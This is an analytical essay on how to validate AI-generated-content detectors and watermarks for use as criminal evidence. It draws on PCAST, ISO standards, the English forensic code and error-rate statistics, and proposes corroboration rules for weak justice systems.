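There seems to be no agreed standard for when an AI-content detector is good enough to use in a criminal case. Forensic science already has most of what such a standard would need, because courts have faced the same problem with fingerprints, bullets and bite marks.

### What existing standards require

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed methods that match traces to people. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, accepts a method as valid only if it follows a consistent procedure and several studies have measured its false positive rate and the share of true matches it finds. The studies must use many samples that come from the relevant populations and are as poor in quality as those in real cases. Neither the examiners nor anyone in contact with them may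 know the right answers. The researchers must fix the design in advance, have no stake in the outcome and release their data and software.

PCAST also rejected error rates drawn from casework. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified that the error rate was one in 11 million cases, because the bureau knew of one mistake in 11 years and had made 11 million identifications. That calculation works only if every mistake came to light. A detector vendor relies on the same assumption when it cites the lack of wrongful arrests reported by customers as evidence of accuracy.

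The US Department of Justice refused to follow PCAST's recommendations and later published a statement rejecting the view that only "black-box" studies can establish validity. In these studies, many examiners judge samples whose origin the researchers know. The department's objection is weaker for AI detectors. The FBI needed 169 examiners for its black-box study of 744 fingerprint pairs, but a computer can score thousands of clips overnight, and nobody can validate a neural network by examining how it reaches its answers.

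PCAST treated a method as scientifically unreliable if it wrongly declared a match as often as one time in 20. *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017) points out that the report barely explains this figure. A limit on false positives alone would suit detectors badly, because a tool that flagged 4 percent of genuine clips and 5 percent of fakes would meet it but be almost worthless. PCAST accepted in an addendum that the tolerable error rate depends on context.

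ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to estimate the uncertainty of its results. Accreditation under it doesn't guarantee good work, though many courts treat it as a mark of quality. PCAST cites an estimate that at least 50 major American laboratories reported fraud, failed proficiency tests, misleading testimony or similar problems between 2005 and 2011, and 28 of them were accredited.

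England and Wales have the most detailed rules, in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2*, which took effect in October 2025. A laboratory must write each user requirement for a method as a single, testable statement and set pass marks before the experiments begin. Someone who neither developed the method nor ran the validation then evaluates the results. If the method misses a pass mark, the laboratory must declare that it failed rather than adjust it and carry on. The code covers forensic units, so an officer who uploads a clip to an online detector may fall outside it.

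Part 4 of ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025) covers how a person or a statistical model gets from observations to an opinion. It separates investigative interpretation, which helps police find explanations, from evaluative interpretation, which weighs evidence for a decision. It includes likelihood ratios but also allows categorical opinions, so an expert could follow it and still testify that a clip is fake. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) explains how laboratories can meet the standard with methods based on data. ISO charges 100 Swiss francs for Part 4, which is a lot for a legal aid lawyer in Lagos or Patna.

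None of these documents covers the problems that the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force sees every week. anlen and Wojciak built the TRIED benchmark from cases the Force handled between March 2023 and April 2025 and from interviews with its experts and the fact-checkers it supports. The benchmark is a checklist covering six areas: real-world conditions, transparency, access, fairness, durability, and fit with other ways of verifying material. The checklist includes whether outside teams tested the tool on compressed files, local languages and different skin tones, and whether the developer will withdraw it once updates stop. It has no pass mark, so a tool could meet most of the criteria even if its false positive rate were unknown.

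TRIED advises developers to describe their training data and methods only in general terms, because forgers could exploit the details. Under the English code, however, commercial confidentiality doesn't override disclosure, and refusing to disclose may prevent a method from being used. Both concerns are fair, but a court can usually satisfy both. The defence expert mostly needs to test the tool on files of their own choosing, under a confidentiality order if necessary, and that reveals little that would help a forger.

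### How to test a detector

A laboratory should first write down what the tool will be used for, in terms specific enough to test, such as "flag no more than 1 in 1,000 genuine phone videos that a messaging app has compressed" rather than "detect deepfakes". It should also define what counts as a positive, because a flag for night-mode processing doesn't show that the scene was faked. A tool that only helps an officer decide which complaint to read first can make more mistakes than one whose result goes to a judge. A tool for screening thousands of clips needs a far lower false positive rate than one for a single disputed clip, because a screened clip is less likely to be fake than a disputed one.

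The laboratory then needs genuine files that resemble the exhibits. Volunteers could film on the phones that people in the region own, speak the local languages, record some clips at night, and send every clip through the usual apps. For text, police archives already hold thousands of statements from before ChatGPT, and people almost certainly wrote nearly all of them. A force could run a detector on a sample to measure the missing false positive rate for police statements, but it would need a version of the tool that doesn't send confidential statements to the vendor's server.

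The test set also needs fakes, including recent ones. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) tested twenty detectors on the output of ten image generators released over four years and found that accuracy fell over time from 99.5 to 76 percent. A few hundred fakes are usually enough. If a tool catches 90 of 100, its true detection rate is probably between 82 and 95 percent. That uncertainty hardly changes how strong a flag is as evidence, whereas uncertainty about a very low false positive rate can change it tenfold.

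People who work for neither the vendor nor the investigating force should choose the test files and keep the answers from the operators. Magnet Forensics (2026), which sells software to investigators, announced a peer-reviewed study of its system for authenticating media. Twenty trained examiners and the system each assessed 14 video files. To its credit, the company included social media clips and files chosen to be difficult. But it was testing its own product, and although the examiners made 280 judgements, the software assessed only 14 files. Even if all 14 had been genuine and the software had accepted every one, its false positive rate could still have been as high as 19 percent.

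Test results apply only to the version the laboratory tested, so the purchase contract should freeze that version or require notice of changes. As a simple extra safeguard, the laboratory can run a fixed set of reference files on the same day as the exhibit. If their scores differ from the recorded ones, the vendor has changed something. Under the English code, a laboratory must repeat the validation when a change could affect results, and even replacing a machine with another of the same model may call for a check because its software could differ. The code also warns that repeating a test on the same files risks tuning the method to those files, so a full retest should include some new ones.

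The tool should be able to return "inconclusive", and the laboratory should report how often it does. PCAST imagines a method that examines 1,000 samples, returns 990 inconclusive results and wrongly declares a match in the other 10. Dividing 10 by 1,000 gives a false positive rate of 1 percent, but every conclusive answer was wrong. PCAST therefore says the rate given to a jury should be calculated from conclusive results only. A likelihood ratio needs no such correction if it compares the share of all fakes flagged with the share of all genuine items flagged.

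The laboratory has to convert the tool's score into that ratio with its own data. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* describes a method that, under certain assumptions, reduces to a straight line:

ln(likelihood ratio) = a × score + b

Suppose a detector's scores on clean clips are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for genuine files and 2 for fakes. The natural log of the likelihood ratio is then 2 × score − 2, so a score of 3 gives a likelihood ratio of about 55. If compression raises the genuine average to 1 and nothing else changes, the log becomes score − 1.5, and the same score gives a ratio of only 4.5. An expert who calibrated on clean clips would therefore overstate the evidence from a compressed clip about twelvefold. Published research seldom helps because, as Biswas notes,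 most papers on deepfake detection report accuracy but not whether the scores are well calibrated.

Laboratories should also publish their failures, including failed validations, abandoned versions and every flag that later proved wrong. The English code requires a short statement of validation that covers weaknesses as well as strengths, ideally in plain language on no more than two sides of A4. A lawyer with half an hour for a case could read a statement of that length.

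### How many genuine files?

If a tool's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors on n genuine files is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit that PCAST wants juries to hear is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources*, found no false positives when they ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts. With 95 percent confidence, that puts the false positive rate below about 1.5 percent. The vendors state a rate of about 1 in 10,000, which may well be right, but confirming it would take about 30,000 human-written texts without an error. The two detectors also caught every AI text in the benchmark, but they failed to flag about 30 percent of 105 articles from websites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI text. Some of those articles may have been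 written by people, but the gap is a reason to distrust clean benchmark results.

Larger tests can allow for a few errors:

| False positives found | Files needed to show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |

The laboratory has to choose the number of test files in advance. Otherwise it could keep adding files until the tool passes. The smallest test takes the least work but is more likely to fail a good tool. It uses 3,000 files and allows no errors, so a tool with an actual false positive rate of 0.03 percent would pass only about 41 percent of the time. The same tool would pass the test of 6,300 files, which allows two errors, about 71 percent of the time.

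These numbers apply to each group of files for which the laboratory wants to state a rate. Three languages, four kinds of phone and three ways of forwarding a clip make 36 groups, which would need 108,000 files at 3,000 each. With 300 files each, the laboratory would need 10,800 and could show a rate below 1 percent in every group. It shouldn't combine the groups to claim a lower rate. If a tool wrongly flagged 9 of the 300 Tamil clips from one cheap phone and nothing else, its overall rate would be 0.08 percent, but the rate that matters to a Tamil speaker with that phone would be 3 percent.

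The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a detector that misjudges one clip from a phone is likely to misjudge others from the same phone. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of clips by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of clips per phone and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.1, then 3,000 clips from 60 phones count as only about 500 independent clips, and finding no errors would show that the error rate is below 0.6 percent. If the 3,000 clips came from 600 phones, finding no errors would show a rate below about 0.14 percent. It is therefore better to recruit more volunteers than to ask each for more clips.

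Here is how some of the tests described so far compare:

| Tool and genuine material | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4, web pages from before 2022 | 2 of 20,100 | 0.03% |
| Pangram and GPTZero, benchmark texts | 0 of 200 each | 1.5% |
| Hive, images from three tests | 1 of 253 | 1.9% |
| Hive, videos | 3 of 32 | 22% |

Pangram 4 meets a false positive limit of 0.1 percent on web pages, but no published test seems to show that any tool meets that limit on the kind of material found in criminal cases.

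### Watermarks

Because a generator inserts a watermark on purpose, a watermark detector should in principle make fewer false accusations than software that judges style. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three methods for marking text. In the method called KGW, the generator uses the previous word to split the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list and favours green words. The detector counts the green words and computes how far the count is above what chance would produce. If half the vocabulary is green, the formula for a text of n words with g green ones is:

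z = (g − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

The study used 50-token texts and a threshold of 4. With half the vocabulary green, a text of that length needs 40 green tokens to be flagged. If the tokens in human writing were green or red at random, about 1 text in 84,000 would reach that number. Real prose repeats phrases, so the true rate could be higher, but starting from a calculable rate is an advantage that ordinary classifiers lack.

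The drawback is that many watermarked texts don't contain 40 green words. KGW missed 21 of 30 unaltered watermarked texts, Unigram missed 25, and an open version of Google's SynthID-Text missed 24. On control texts without a watermark, KGW and Unigram made no errors in 237, while SynthID-Text flagged 10 of 184 (5.4 percent), including a standard typing-test sentence. Tamim and Khan call the controls human, although an AI model had reworded them. The flags are still errors because nobody had inserted the watermark. In this test, SynthID-Text was therefore only about 3.7 times as likely to flag a watermarked text as a control text. For KGW, this likelihood ratio is at least 20 or so.

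After an AI model reworded the texts, KGW and Unigram no longer detected any of the watermarks they had found before, and SynthID-Text detected only one of its 59. This doesn't make the original positive results wrong, because a paraphrase is a new text and its lack of a watermark is not evidence about the original. Tamim and Khan are therefore mistaken when they imagine a defence lawyer discrediting the prosecution's exhibit by paraphrasing it in court and showing that the watermark is gone. Easy removal mainly means that a missing watermark doesn't show that a human wrote the text, which matters to victims and to anyone trying to prove their own authorship.

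Tamim and Khan are still right that these watermarks aren't ready for court. An expert couldn't give a stable error rate, since moving SynthID-Text's threshold by 10 percent in either direction changed 93.6 percent of its verdicts. However, they tested only short texts and didn't test Google's production system. Their scoring system gives points for 12 criteria, such as peer review and documentation, and Unigram scored 40 out of 60, just enough for "conditionally forensic ready", although it had missed 83 percent of the marked texts. A validation standard should therefore set limits on measured error rates, so that good paperwork can't make up for high ones.

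Image watermarks look more promising. Most of the AI images in which Ali found no OpenAI watermark were posted before the marks began to appear. Among the 55 images posted after that, the checker found the mark in about 65 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least about 40. The marks also survived X's processing.

*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) goes further and argues that three image watermarks combined could satisfy American admissibility rules. The combination was 92.1 percent accurate on tampered images, against 71 to 88 percent for single watermarks in earlier work. But the accuracy figure doesn't show how many unmarked photographs it flagged. The paper also counts its own submission to reviewers as meeting the peer review criterion, which no judge should accept.

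A watermark can mislead even when the detector works perfectly. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, by a Microsoft team (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), warns of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic, for example by having an AI tool retouch a corner of a genuine photograph. The team recommends combining watermarks with cryptographically signed records of a file's origin, and showing the public only high-confidence results while letting forensic investigators see weaker signals. It also wants the industry to keep people from discrediting authentic media because it lacks a signed record. A police force that adopted this advice would have to tell the magistrate when a signal was weak, or the magistrate would treat it as strong.

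### A court tool that couldn't decide

Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo co-directs a Canadian project to build a free, open-source detector for courts and people without lawyers. The software combines votes from several algorithms on whether an item is AI-generated. Grossman told The Canadian Press (*Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'*, 2026) that it had seemed effective in the laboratory, but that the algorithms didn't agree enough to help in the two real situations where she tried it. She attributed part of the difficulty to compression, lost metadata and the likelihood that the original file will be gone by the time a case reaches court.

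Two attempts are too few to judge the tool, and the two-year project is only about halfway through. Giving no result is also the right response to a damaged file. A free website that returned "91 percent AI" for the same file would look more useful, but its result could put someone in jail. Still, the Canadian tool currently has no published false positive rate, so it couldn't meet the standard proposed here even if the algorithms agreed. Grossman says someone will always have to testify about why they reached a conclusion, and now expects part of the solution to come from law and public education.

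### Exclude, investigate or admit?

Until tools pass such tests, courts and police can exclude detector results completely, use them only as leads, or admit them and let the judge decide how much weight they deserve.

Excluding detector results is the simplest rule, and it would protect defendants from a magistrate who takes a percentage at face value. But it would also stop a defendant from using a good detector to show that the prosecution's recording is synthetic. Officers would judge videos by eye instead, as the officer in the Spone case did, and make mistakes that way. Sometimes there are also few other ways to check a recording. For example, anlen and Wojciak describe detection tools as indispensable for fabricated phone calls, where searching for an earlier copy achieves nothing.

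The normal approach to evidence is to admit the results and let the judge decide how much weight to give them. This would let courts benefit from the best detectors now, and it is reasonable where the defence has an expert and the judge has time, but in a weak justice system the judge may never hear the error rate.

If detectors are to be used only as leads, the rule needs an enforceable definition of corroboration, because police forces already say they use face matches only as leads, and officers have made arrests on them anyway. A workable definition is evidence that would exist, and would support the same conclusion, even if nobody had run the tool. The original video from which a forger took somebody's face qualifies, and so does a second recording of the same event. An officer's agreement with the score after seeing it does not qualify, nor does a second detector's result on the same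 compressed file or a witness's choice of the software's candidate from a photo lineup. The prosecution would need such evidence both that the clip is fake and that the accused made or knowingly shared it.

Suppose police receive 1,000 complaints about compressed clips, half of which are fake, and their detector flags 450 of the fakes and 100 of the genuine clips. If they act on the detector alone, they proceed in 550 cases, 100 of them mistaken. If the rule requires independent corroboration, and officers find it for 70 percent of the flagged fakes and find misleading corroboration for 10 percent of the flagged genuine clips, they proceed in 325 cases, 10 of them mistaken. The rule spares 90 innocent people but holds up 135 sound cases. It is less attractive if corroboration is much rarer in real cases or if detectors make far fewer errors on compressed files.

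For weak justice systems, the corroboration rule is the best of the three options, and it should apply to arrest, bail and conviction. Before an arrest, a detector's flag could still justify asking a platform to preserve account records, copying the original file with the owner's consent or interviewing a witness. At trial, a validated tool could support an expert's likelihood ratio but should never be the only evidence that a clip is fake. The accused should face a lower bar, because a defendant only has to raise a reasonable doubt. But both sides should have to disclose every tool they ran, not only the one that helped them.

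### What about victims of real deepfakes?

The strongest objection to all this comes from people who work with victims. Someone who finds a fabricated sexual video of herself online needs help within hours, and a rule that police must gather more evidence can sound like an excuse for doing nothing, especially in the many countries where police already often fail to act.

Most of the help she needs doesn't depend on a detector, though. She can testify that she never made the video, which is direct evidence that doesn't rely on software. Often she or a friend can find the photograph that the forger used. Removing the video and preserving the account records sends nobody to jail, so much weaker evidence is enough for those steps. Some laws also apply whether an image is real or AI-made. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, covers both kinds of intimate images when they are published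 without consent, so a prosecutor doesn't have to rely on software to tell them apart.

Loose rules can hurt victims as well. If police accept every flag from a tool like Hive's, which missed about two thirds of the fake videos in one test, they will probably also trust it when it flags nothing, and tell a woman that a fake video of her is real. A result of "not AI-generated" should therefore never close a complaint on its own. Hashmi and colleagues show how hard it has become to prove with software that an image is real. They certify an image as authentic only if known generators can't reproduce it. Of 3,000 Reddit images, 1,116 passed that test against a 2022 generator, but only 55 to 79 passed against 2024 generators.

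Fabricated audio remains the difficult case. If a recording is presented as a private conversation and both speakers deny having it, there may be no source clip or second recording to check it against. The corroboration rule would therefore let some forgers escape. Police could still look for the account that first posted the file or for voice-cloning software on a suspect's computer, and either would be better evidence of who made the recording than any detector result.

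### Who would pay for the tests?

A poor country's police can't be expected to run a research programme, and a standard that only rich laboratories can meet might drive officers to untested websites. But the testing takes less work than it seems. If each clip takes five minutes to record, forward and log, 3,000 clips take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. If 600 volunteers share the work, each spends 25 minutes.

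Countries can also share the work of testing. Courts from Morocco to Iraq use Arabic, and people across a continent use many of the same cheap phones and messaging apps. A regional body could collect the files, test each new version of the main tools and publish the error rates by language and phone. The English code allows a laboratory to adopt somebody else's validation if it checks that the data fit its own needs. A local laboratory might then run only 300 genuine local clips, and if the tool flagged none, that would be good evidence of a local false positive rate below 1 percent. The regional body should hold back some of its files, because a vendor could train on any it published. PCAST's demand for several studies by separate groups applies here too, since an error in a shared test would affect every court that relied on it.

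The defence has to be able to use the same system. anlen and Wojciak ask governments to pay for journalists and human rights workers to have access to detection tools, and defendants need access at least as much. Police contracts could require vendors to give defence experts free runs on the same version at the same threshold. The state would also have to pay for the experts, but not for a new investigation every time. One specialist could write a general report on a tool's error rates for lawyers to file in every case that involves it, and could testify by video when the facts of a case call for more.

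If a government can't afford even that, its police can still use detectors to decide which complaints to look at first, but they can't fairly ask a court to detain somebody on the result. Holding the wrong person for months also costs money in prison places and lost wages, and the detainee, who never agreed to the test, pays most of it.
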